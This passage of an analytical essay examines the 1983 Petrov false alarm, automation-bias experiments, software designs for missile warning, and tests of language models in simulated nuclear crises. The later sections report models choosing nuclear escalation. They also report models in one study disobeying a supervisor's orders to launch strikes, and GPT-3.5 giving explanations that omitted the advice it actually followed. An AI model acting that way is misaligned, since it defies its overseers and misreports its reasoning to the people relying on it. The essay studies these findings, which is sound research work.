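All of these alarms ended peacefully, and Horowitz and colleagues note that there are no known instances of accidental war. Researchers trying to learn what makes a false alarm fatal therefore have no fatal cases to compare with the harmless ones. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) had to extrapolate the "timeline for a catastrophe" in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* from the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995.

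The unbroken run of good outcomes is too short to rule out a one in ten chance of war from each alarm. It consists of seven alarms: the four above, Petrov's, and the two earlier Soviet ones that Podvig describes. If each had carried that risk, all seven would still have ended peacefully 48 per cent of the time (0.9^7). There were thousands of smaller false indications, but nearly all were too trivial to test anybody's judgement. The record may also be biased towards good outcomes, because a large nuclear war might have left no historians to count the alarms.

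We can learn even less about other officers from one officer's decision. Suppose we have no idea what share of Soviet duty officers would have called the alarm false, and treat every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If an officer picked at random then calls it false, our best estimate of the share rises from 50 to 67 per cent, but we can be 95 per cent sure only that it lies between about 16 and 99 per cent.

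Petrov was not picked at random, which makes the inference weaker still. People know his name because he called the alarm false. If he had confirmed it and a higher command post had rejected it 15 minutes later for lack of radar evidence, the episode might have been recorded only as a line in a semi-official history, or not at all. Other Soviet officers may have confirmed false alarms and been quietly overruled by their superiors, or dozens may have dismissed false alarms so routinely that nobody wrote it down. The first possibility would make Petrov look more unusual and the second less so, and the Soviet documents that might help show which is true are not public.

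### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers can test more directly how often people go along with a machine that is wrong. Automation bias, the over-trust in machines that worries Kania, leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong output, such as by confirming a false alarm, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, such as by overlooking a real attack that the computer missed. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable.

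Horowitz and colleagues cite flight-simulator experiments in which people with a very good but imperfect automated system were more likely to overlook problems that the system did not point out. They also followed its advice even when their training suggested that the plane was in danger.

Real accidents are harder to classify. Kania used the USS Vincennes as an example of a crew that trusted a wrong identification. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the opposite account in *What is Human in Judgment?*, writing that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. If their account is right, people overruled a machine and killed 290 people on the airliner as a result. Admirers of Petrov tend to leave out cases like this.

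*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, by Horowitz and Kahn (2023; published in a journal in 2024), reports the largest experiment in a military setting. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each.

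In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The researchers randomly varied all of this, as well as whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. How often they did so after AI advice depended on their background in AI, scored by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent in the middle, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round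 wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right.

This fits the idea that Petrov's technical background protected him. He would have been near the top of the scale, while colleagues who had only learned to operate the equipment might have been in the middle, where people relied on the machine most. But the difference is just nine percentage points, which suggests that his colleagues would have been somewhat more trusting than he was, not that they would all have obeyed the screen. The curve also counts every changed answer, including those where the AI was right and the participant was wrong at first. And few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

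In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. One of their hypotheses, that military people would be more prone to automation bias than civilians, bears on Petrov's remark about professional soldiers.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the civilians did, in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds that the researchers analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Those are percentages of all the easier rounds analysed, including rounds in which the AI was right. In a second analysis, restricted to rounds in which the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. These predicted rates are the ones comparable to *a*, the chance that an assessor confirms a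 false alarm.

The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make excessive doubt far more common than excessive trust, but this figure is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, yet they report 516 rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number of *all* the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent = 519). They therefore seem to have counted as averse to the AI's advice some cadets who were right from the start, heard the AI agree, and kept their answer.

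There are other reasons for caution. The civilians got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 per cent. The civilians may have followed bad advice because they didn't know the answer, although the difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores. The civilian survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. American cadets who have taken classes on AI are poor stand-ins for Soviet officers in 1983, and nobody in the experiment thought that a wrong answer would start a war. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that military training by itself makes people defer to machines.

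The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested extensively as when it was still being tested, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This result may be the most relevant to Petrov. People with military training seem to take notice when they hear that a system is unproven, and everybody at Serpukhov-15 had reason to think that their own system was unproven.

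### Officers beside more accurate systems

Horowitz and colleagues use Petrov as an example of someone who avoided automation bias, even though the siren, the large flashing red screen and the computer's highest level of confidence all encouraged it. They suggest that a more accurate display would have shown "flash" instead of "launch", because the satellite had measured only a flash of light. The officer would then have had to work out what the flash meant, which takes time but makes the uncertainty obvious.

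Their reading is fair, but Petrov was probably less tempted to defer to the machine than it seems. Horowitz and colleagues also write that people are slow to trust a machine and defer to it only once they believe it works. Oko had been in full service for nine months and had a poor record, so an officer who doubted it was judging it by its history. His example is therefore weak evidence of how an officer would respond to a warning system that had been right every day for twenty years.

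Another officer would probably have been more trusting of the warning system. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This bias can lead to errors like the Patriot shootdowns that Kania cites. The crews had the final say over firing, but Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Patriot operators now train on similar scenarios.

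Better software therefore makes false alarms rarer but also makes officers less likely to catch them. If *f* is the number of false alarms a year, the number that an officer confirms is:

*f* × *a*

Suppose, with invented figures, that an old system produces ten false alarms a year and its sceptical crew confirms one in ten. A new system produces only one false alarm a year, but its crew has learned to trust it and confirms nine in ten. Confirmed false alarms fall only from 1 to 0.9 a year, so a tenfold improvement in the machine has made the country hardly any safer. If the new system instead produced one false alarm in ten years, it would be much safer than the old one even if its crew confirmed every alarm.

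An accurate enough system can therefore be worth having even if it makes the officer useless as a check. A system is dangerous when it is accurate enough to win the crew's trust but still wrong often enough that they should doubt it. Planners would have trouble telling which kind they had, because serious false alarms are rare and either kind could go a few years without one.

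## Whether software could have recognised the false alarm

A programmer could have written most of Petrov's reasons for doubt as simple rules, even for the computers of 1983, but it would have been hard to know beforehand which rules to write. Both points are relevant to the premise that a machine in his place would have confirmed the alarm.

### Petrov's reasons as rules for a program

Of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm, the small number of missiles would have been the easiest to program. The computer already counted launches, and one more line of code could have compared the count with the massive attack that Soviet planners expected. Instead, the designers made the alert level rise with the count and gave the program no information about what an American first strike would look like.

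The program could also easily have used the operators' failure to see a missile. A computer of that time probably could not have searched the picture for a faint plume, but an operator could have pressed a key for "nothing seen". The program could then have held back the higher alert until the picture and the infrared detector agreed. Modern software could examine the picture directly, although glare might have affected both telescopes.

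Higher up the chain of command, the formal signal that had to precede any launch order apparently already required a radar track. A program at Serpukhov-15 with the same requirement would have had to wait about 15 minutes for the radars.

Petrov also knew that the system was new and unreliable. A program can store a record of past false alarms and use it to lower the reliability rating of new ones. It could also start with a low rating before it had any record. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, notes that false alarms are more common when a warning system is new. But Oko's designers would have chosen that starting rating, and their software gave this alarm its highest level of reliability.

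His other reasons are harder to program. Petrov said the signal had passed through thirty layers of verification too quickly to be believable. A program could time its own checks and flag a suspiciously fast result, but a programmer would have had to think of that in advance. Petrov also thought a surprise attack unlikely. A program would need that judgement as a number, and in 1983 the number would probably have come from Soviet intelligence, whose forecasting program tended to reproduce the leaders' fears.

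Some programs could have rejected the alarm, but the Soviet military might not have installed one of them. The false alarm passed every check in the program the military did install. A second program by the same designers would probably have confirmed the alarm if it used only Oko's data, although a program that waited for radar data would not have confirmed it.

### Checks that Petrov did not have

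Astronomers can calculate the Sun's position years ahead, and the control centre knew where its satellites were. A program could therefore have worked out where glare was likely at any given moment and marked detections there as doubtful.

Somebody would still have had to decide how large the doubtful area should be. Forden and colleagues describe the satellite, the Malmstrom missile field and the Sun as lying on a straight line, but this can only be roughly right. It was early afternoon in Montana, and the Sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon. The satellite was at most about 12 degrees above it by Podvig's figures, because a higher satellite could not have seen missiles against black space.

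A level mirror at Malmstrom would have reflected the sunlight upwards at 40 degrees, well above the satellite. To produce a mirror-like reflection that reached the satellite, the surface must have been tilted by at least 14 degrees, half the difference between 40 degrees and the satellite's elevation. That is quite possible, since clouds are not flat. A program that allowed only for level clouds would therefore have accepted the alarm as real. Allowing for tilts of up to 20 degrees might have prevented this, but the program would then have treated the satellite's warnings as unreliable for more of each day.

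Checking against a satellite that views from elsewhere is better, because it doesn't depend on understanding how clouds can cause false alarms. A program could have held back the alarm, whatever its cause, if a second satellite was in position and detected nothing.

American warning satellites already checked whether a bright spot moved. Forden and colleagues explain that each satellite spun once every ten seconds and measured the infrared light from patches of ground about a kilometre across. The system compared the brightness of each patch with measurements taken ten seconds before and after. In that time a missile has usually moved into another patch, but a sunlit cloud has hardly moved.

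A similar check might or might not have caught the error in 1983. If one patch of cloud after another reflected sunlight, the bright spot could have looked like a moving object.

### What the Soviet Union changed in Oko

Programmers rewrote the software after the inquiry to filter out such reflections, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Forden and colleagues also mention changes to the hardware. Neither source describes the new filter, so it is unclear whether the filter uses the Sun's position, the movement of the spot or something else.

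The best-documented change is the geostationary satellite that reached its position at 24 degrees west in May 1984 and gave Oko its second view of the missile fields. Podvig writes that it was an ordinary Oko satellite with the same grazing angle as the others, so glare could still blind it.

The Soviet Union had planned such satellites before the false alarm. According to Podvig's history, it launched an experimental early-warning satellite into geostationary orbit in 1975. In 1981 it registered the position at 24 degrees west with the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates satellite positions. The alarm may have sped up the work, or led the military to use the satellites it already had instead of waiting for a newer type.

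One such satellite does not fully solve the problem, because the Sun is almost directly in its line of sight around sunrise or sunset. Forden and colleagues explain that two satellites, one on each side of the United States, would ensure that at least one could see a launch at any time of day. The Soviet Union reserved positions over the Pacific as well, but Podvig found that by 2002 neither it nor Russia had put a warning satellite in any of them. Operating satellites there required a new control station in the Far East.

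The Soviet government ordered satellites that could detect missiles against the Earth's surface in September 1979, four years before the false alarm, so the order was not a response to the alarm. The first of these satellites was launched in February 1991.

Forden and colleagues thought polarising filters might reduce glare, much as sunglasses do, but by 2000 nobody had tried them on a warning satellite.

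### Later false alarms had other causes

The new filter dealt with an error the programmers already understood, so it is weak evidence that their software would recognise the next error. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an undated list on the defence website GlobalSecurity, describes ten cases between 1978 and 2015. It gives few sources and reads like a machine translation, and its claim that the 1983 alarm never left the early-warning system conflicts with Podvig's account. But its descriptions of two alarms in 1978 and 1979 broadly match his.

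In July 1978, according to the list, a radar near Irkutsk tracked a Chinese test missile heading for a Chinese desert. The software reported an attack on the Soviet Union because, to save memory, it used a simplified map of the protected area that did not match the real border. The program corrected itself 25 seconds later, when it placed the impact point in China. Software of that period could therefore recognise a false alarm if better data arrived and the programmers had prepared for that kind of correction.

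Other causes were unrelated to maps. In 1981, equipment on a research satellite interfered with a radar. In 1985, a program failed to recognise the Soviet Union's own test missile, flying unusually high. In 2012, a mismatch between programs produced a false warning, and something similar happened in 2015.

The Sun disturbed the warning system three times in under four years. It swamped radars with radio noise in 1980 and 1982, and shone into an infrared telescope on an Oko satellite in 1983. A filter for solar radio noise would not have prevented the 1983 fault. The radar incidents might have led an engineer to check the satellites for solar interference, but only with a general understanding of what had gone wrong, which a rule against repeating the same fault would not provide.

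Forden calls this habit solving the "last problem". After blaming the November 1979 false alarm on a training tape, the US Defense Department built a separate training facility so that nobody could load one into the warning computers again. Seven months later, a faulty chip caused another false alarm.

Any claim that modern AI would have caught the 1983 error has the same problem, because whoever designs the test today already knows that sunlight caused the error. A fair test would use a kind of error that the programmers did not know about when they finished the software.

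### The chance that five missiles were real

Petrov's argument about the number of missiles can be put into Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a cause once some evidence has arrived. It needs three quantities:

- *p*, the chance that an American attack begins on a given day, before anyone sees an alarm (the prior)
- *r*, the chance that a real attack would show exactly five missiles
- *f*, the chance that a false alarm showing exactly five missiles occurs on a given day without an attack

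The chance that the alarm is real is then:

*pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The following figures are invented for illustration. Let *p* be 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 270 years. Let *f* be 1 in 10,000, or about one such false alarm every 27 years. Let *r* be 1 in 1,000, since planners expected a massive strike. The chance that the five missiles are real is then about 0.01 per cent, and a program using these figures would correctly classify the alarm as false.

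The prior probability of an attack is higher in a crisis. The table shows the result for three priors and two views of how often a real attack would begin with five missiles.

| Chance of an attack that day | Five missiles in 1 of 1,000 attacks | Five missiles in 1 of 10 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 99% |

For the same alarm, the same formula can give answers ranging from almost certainly false to almost certainly real. Petrov put the odds at 50-50. To get that result with *r* at 1 in 1,000, he would have had to believe there was a 1 in 11 chance of war breaking out that day. He may have been that worried, or the siren may have affected him more than his own argument justified.

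Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, write that leaders may be more inclined during a crisis to launch in response to apparently credible signs of an attack. A crisis would then raise the probability that the program reports and also make leaders more willing to act on it.

Estimating *r* is no easier. An enemy might use a few missiles to kill the leadership before a larger attack. The warning system might also detect only five missiles in the first moments of an attack with five hundred, so the program would have to wait a little before relying on the count.

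The formula gives a much worse answer when a false alarm looks like a massive attack. Before November 1979, an American programmer might have put the daily chance of such a false alarm at one in a million. If 90 per cent of real attacks would look massive, then with the peacetime prior the program would have calculated a 90 per cent chance that the November alarm was real. Assuming one massive false alarm in ten years would have given 3 per cent instead, but only the November alarm showed that the one-in-a-million estimate was far too low.

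Forden points out that Oko could also have registered the glare as hundreds of launches. The Soviet Union might then have launched its missiles by mistake. Petrov would certainly have lost his best-known reason for doubting the alarm, which was that it reported so few launches.

### Fixed rules

The simplest design is a list of rules written by people, and few designs handle foreseen errors better. Engineers can read every rule and test it with invented cases, and the program applies the same rules however frightened the people around it are. Several rules could have stopped the 1983 alarm, and computers of the time could have run them.

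A rule that dismissed every alarm for fewer than fifty missiles would have been right on 26 September, but it would also have dismissed five real missiles aimed at Moscow. Soviet leaders would then have lost time to take shelter or telephone Washington. An enemy who knew the rule could also have exploited it by launching 49 missiles first.

Lowering the limit to three would catch the real attack on Moscow but would also confirm the false alarm. Both cases show five missiles, so no limit gets both right, and only other evidence can tell them apart.

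The rule makes more sense as advice about how to respond. Five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, so its leaders could wait for the radars whether or not the missiles were real. A program that displayed "small attack or error: wait for radar" would have helped in both cases, but there would not have been enough evidence for it to display "false alarm".

A rule that treated small numbers of missiles as suspect would also have missed the November 1979 error, when the screens showed a massive and realistic attack. A rule that checked for consistency might have caught the next American alarm, in June 1980, because real missiles do not vanish and reappear. Forden writes that the displays jumped from two missiles to none and then to 200, and that different command posts did not always see the same number.

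More detailed rules can still fail by coincidence. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 resembled an American Trident missile in several ways. Its burnt-out third stage trailed behind it much as a Trident's discarded first stage would, its fourth stage climbed like a Trident's second, and it dropped its nosecone at a similar height and speed. Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the Russian radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm when they detected these signs. Each match looked like further confirmation that it was a Trident, although all came from the same harmless rocket.

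### An anomaly detector that learns from data

An anomaly detector is a program that learns what ordinary data look like and flags anything that differs, so nobody has to foresee the cause of the next error. The lack of real attacks to train on also matters less, because the program learns mainly from ordinary days.

Russia's satellites sent essentially all their data to the ground, whereas American satellites transmitted only about half of one per cent of what they collected. Forden and colleagues call the resulting Russian record of natural phenomena enviable and think it could help designers reduce false alarms.

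A detector trained on that record might still have failed in 1983. According to Podvig, the satellites' tracks lay about 30 degrees further west until early 1981, so the satellites picked up different glare. By September 1983 the record covered only two autumns from the right positions. Cosmos 1382, launched in June 1982, had been through only one autumn equinox. If no high cloud was in the right place then, the detector would have had no example of the effect from that satellite.

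Even with a full record, unusual data are not necessarily false. An attack with hundreds of missiles would produce the most unusual data the detector had ever received. The detector would flag both the sunlight and the attack, so the program would need another way to tell them apart.

Engineers could add real missile launches to the training data. American satellites reportedly detected every Scud that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War, and test launches provide more data. But an attack by hundreds of intercontinental missiles exists only in simulations, whose programmers have to guess how the enemy would attack. A detector trained on these simulations might miss an attack that their programmers had not imagined.

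An enemy who knew when glare would affect the satellites could launch then, so that real missiles appeared among signals the detector had learned to dismiss. The enemy could also cause false alarms until the operators made the system less sensitive. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no known solution to adversarial examples, the altered inputs that worry Kania. Attackers can exploit fixed rules too, but engineers can read a rule and look for gaps, which is much harder with a large neural network.

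### Showing an officer the conflicting evidence

A third design leaves the judgement to the officer and uses software to gather evidence. The best argument for it is the November 1979 alarm, which officers dismissed after checking other sensors. Forden and colleagues describe reviewing raw satellite data as a standard part of American threat assessment.

Petrov had to put his evidence together himself, with a siren going off. Better software might have shown him something like this:

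- **Infrared detector:** five launches, highest reliability
- **Satellite picture:** operators see no plume
- **Sunlight:** glare possible over the missile fields
- **Other satellites:** no launches detected, or none in position
- **Radars:** unable to see these missiles for another 12 minutes

The last line would have reminded him that the lack of radar detections was not yet evidence against an attack. The sunlight line would have given him a physical explanation for the alarm as well as an argument about strategy.

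Designers still have to choose what the display includes. If they had forgotten about glare, the line about sunlight would have been missing. But the officer could add what he knew, including that the system was new, so an omission would do less harm than it would in a program that decided alone.

The display could also mislead him in either direction. If it reduced everything to a single probability, automation bias might lead him to ignore the other evidence. But real attacks also produce conflicting evidence, because sensors break down and satellites are out of position. An officer trained to look for reasons to doubt a warning would find some even then, and might wait too long.

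This design is the most promising of the three for an alarm like Petrov's, because evidence against the alarm was already in the building and the leadership had time to wait for more. The design would help less against missiles from a nearby submarine, which would leave almost no time to read a display. A language model could turn the list into a written assessment, though it might add advice of its own.

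### Claims that AI will improve early warning

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, report that some specialists expect AI to improve warning systems. On this view, effective systems "may provide more accurate and timely early warning" and so give leaders more time to think. They cite Cox and Williams (2021) and Horowitz and colleagues (2019) for the view that the technology can be stabilising. They also cite Chyba, Johnson and Futter among scholars who fear the opposite, because machines decide so quickly that a conflict could escalate before people can intervene.

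The 2019 paper supports a narrower claim than its use in this debate might suggest. It uses "automated" for programs that follow rules written by people, unless it states otherwise. Horowitz and colleagues think that more such automation may help operators identify threats faster. They considered machine learning too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control. Machine learning has improved greatly in the seven years since, but there are still no recordings of a nuclear attack to train it on.

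Engineers can measure whether a program is faster, but it is much harder to show that it is more accurate. Under the peacetime prior used above, an attack occurs about once every 270 years. Even if the system detects every attack, an alarm is more likely to be real than false only if false alarms occur less often than attacks. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 820 years of operation without a false alarm. They could save time by running the software on old recordings, but these contain only conditions that have already occurred.

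New AI software would also make an established warning system partly new again. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes a pattern of more false alarms early in a system's life, and that pattern could return just as governments began to rely on the new software.

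## What tests of language models show about escalation

Researchers have tested large language models in simulated nuclear crises since 2024. These tests are the only experimental evidence on whether conclusions about the machines of 1983 apply to current AI. Most of this evidence is indirect because the models usually played or advised a national leader, which was not Petrov's role.

### How a simulated crisis works

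In these tests, a researcher describes a crisis to a language model, tells it which country it leads or advises, and gives it a list of actions that may range from doing nothing to a nuclear attack. Some tests consist of a single question. Others are wargames, in which a program reports each side's move to the other and prompts it for the next one, sometimes for dozens of turns. The researcher ranks the actions by severity and measures escalation by how high the model's choices rank.

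*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early experiment that later ones build on. It tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in games where language models played eight countries. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), none of the models de-escalated over the course of a game, and nothing predicted when they would escalate. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

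One model's explanation for a nuclear attack, "We have it! Let's use it," became famous. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* attributes it to GPT-4, but Rivera and colleagues list it under GPT-4-Base, the version of the model before OpenAI trained it to behave as an assistant. A military would be unlikely to install that version.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with 107 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues with similar results for 12 newer models. In some of its simulations, models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

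### Payne's crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ.

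The models chose from 30 possible actions described in words. Each action also had a number, hidden from the models, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for all-out strategic nuclear war. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use (450) in 86 per cent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. None of them chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

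Press coverage centred on a figure of 95 per cent, which sources use to mean different things. In Payne's paper, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) uses it for threats of nuclear strikes. *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* (Tom's Hardware) uses it for games in which at least one side set off a tactical nuclear weapon, and counts 20 such games out of 21.

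Payne's percentages do not rule out the Tom's Hardware version. They work out to 32 of 42 appearances at or above the tactical level. With two appearances per game, at least 16 games must have reached that level. But the scale ranks the threat of a strategic strike (850) above the use of a tactical weapon, so some of those appearances may have involved only threats.

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that the models cross the nuclear threshold "routinely". Nuclear use looks much less routine when counted by action instead of by game. In *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic on the forum LessWrong notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes on military facilities, or anything more severe, in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

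The same critic objects mainly to the accidents that Payne built into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps more severe, and it never substituted a milder one. These replacements happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a large nuclear campaign in the other.

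Payne reports this, but he also describes GPT-5.2 as willing to wage all-out war, although it never chose to. He attributes Claude's never reaching that level to a learned ceiling, but luck may have helped, because an accident could have turned one of its many strategic threats into all-out war. The objection is fair, but it does not account for the nuclear campaign that GPT-5.2 did choose.

These accidents are the closest Payne's games come to Petrov's problem, because the other side saw an escalation without knowing it was unintended. But the escalation was real, and the games never included a false report of an attack.

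GPT-5.2 also escalated further when it faced a deadline. In games without one, it lost every time to the other models, and its typical peak was 175 on the escalation scale. When the scenario set a time limit, it won 75 per cent of its games and its typical peak was 900. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too. If time pressure was the cause, tests without it would be a poor guide to how an early-warning system behaves when it has only minutes to respond.

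### The same model with different instructions

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that the design of a test affects the results at least as much as the choice of model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. Each escalation scenario offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

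The models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. They chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by up to 8 percentage points for three models and made no significant difference for the other five.

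*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a much more one-sided game. The model advised a nuclear-armed country against one without nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest over a resource. It was instructed to win, and under the rules, launching would bring immediate victory and no retaliation. Nine models played three versions of the game in four languages, 30 times each. Most of them launched nearly every time.

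GPT-5.2 took part in both of these studies and in Payne's, so its results can stand side by side.

| Test | What it counted | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Answers that chose nuclear use | Under 2% |
| Payne, no deadline | Appearances at or above the tactical nuclear level | 17% |
| Payne, with a deadline | Appearances at or above the tactical nuclear level | 100% |
| Touchent, in English | Runs that ended in a launch | 100% |

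The rows measure different things, and a game of many turns gives a model more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does. Even so, the results vary so widely that it is hard to describe GPT-5.2's tendency to escalate without saying what the model was told. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* cites a similar worry about human players, that abstract wargames encourage nuclear use by hiding its moral consequences.

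Touchent's most surprising result is that language affected how often a model launched. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch, it launched in 40 per cent of the English games and none of the Japanese ones. The English figure rose to 93 per cent when the prompt added an instruction to reason in English, and was 37 per cent when the instruction was to reason in Japanese. Some models showed restraint even in English; Claude Opus 4.6, for example, never launched unless it was losing.

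Repeating a question can also change the answer. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to a prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This would be a serious fault in a program that assessed warnings, because it could classify the same alarm as false on one run and real on the next. Engineers can make a model's answers more repeatable without making them right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

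### The closest test to Petrov's situation

Only one experiment resembles Petrov's situation. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a test of 113 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each participant went through five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to look at 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

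Some participants also received risk assessments that they believed came from a specialised AI system, but which Tao had manipulated. One group received reliable advice in all four practice crises, while another saw the system badly overstate the danger in one of them. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the system put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

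Of the people who had seen only reliable advice from the AI adviser, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an adviser and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen it fail once. (With 113 people in all, these percentages fit 11 of 35, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44.) GPT-3.5 launched in none of its ten runs without advice and in nine of ten after reliable advice. For GPT-4, the number of launches rose from none to four. Both models, like the people, were much less likely to launch after seeing the adviser fail.

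In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation left out the AI's advice and described the indicators themselves as looking dangerous. An officer who asked such a model for its reasons would have received a misleading answer and might have mistaken it for a second, independent judgement.

The experiment gives some support to the claim that a machine in Petrov's position would have treated the alarm as real. But Oko had a poor record, so his situation was closer to that of the participants who had seen the system fail, and a model given Oko's history might also have treated the alarm as unreliable. With only ten runs, four launches are compatible with a true launch rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Both models are several generations old. Tao also did not test whether people would have followed a human adviser just as readily.

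The task also differed from Petrov's. The participants had to decide whether to attack first, in a scenario where no missiles had been launched. Estimating the danger, which they also did, was closer to Petrov's job, and reliable advice followed by the false warning raised those estimates too, for both people and models.

No published experiment appears to have given a model from 2025 or 2026 a missile warning with conflicting sensor readings and asked it whether the attack was real. The scenarios of Jensen and colleagues offered no option to request more information, which would have been the best choice for Petrov's superiors in 1983. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a two-player strategy game for language models in which launches happen in secret, and it names an early-warning signal as the natural next experiment. That signal would alert a player to a real launch, so the experiment would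 still not include a false alarm.

### From a leader's choice to an officer's report

American doctrine treats monitoring the situation and making decisions as separate functions of nuclear command, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other, so a model that always advised leaders to hold back could still report sunlight as an attack.

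Tests of whether a model can tell a real attack from a false alarm would also be easier to score. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to compare their models' answers with, since even experts disagree about what a leader should do. Whether missiles are on their way is a matter of fact, so a researcher could give a model both kinds of scenario and count its mistakes.

A fair test based on the Petrov incident would change the number of missiles, the sensors and the cause of the error. Newspapers and websites have told the story for decades, and current models have almost certainly met it in training. A model that reads about five missiles and a Soviet satellite may recognise the story and repeat Petrov's judgement that the alarm was false. Checking whether it mentions Petrov would not be enough, because training text may influence a model's answer without being mentioned in it. Touchent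 suspects that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings made the models more restrained in Japanese, yet none of them mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

Nobody has published evidence that a language model is part of any country's nuclear warning chain. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2022 American strategy for linking military data networks, which relies on AI to interpret incoming information and includes nuclear command and control among its priorities. The strategy is a plan, and it does not show that a language model assesses missile warnings. A likelier early use is the scenario in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, in which a staff officer gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The existing tests are much more relevant to that officer's work than to Petrov's job of assessing missile warnings.

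## Perimeter and the comparison with automated retaliation

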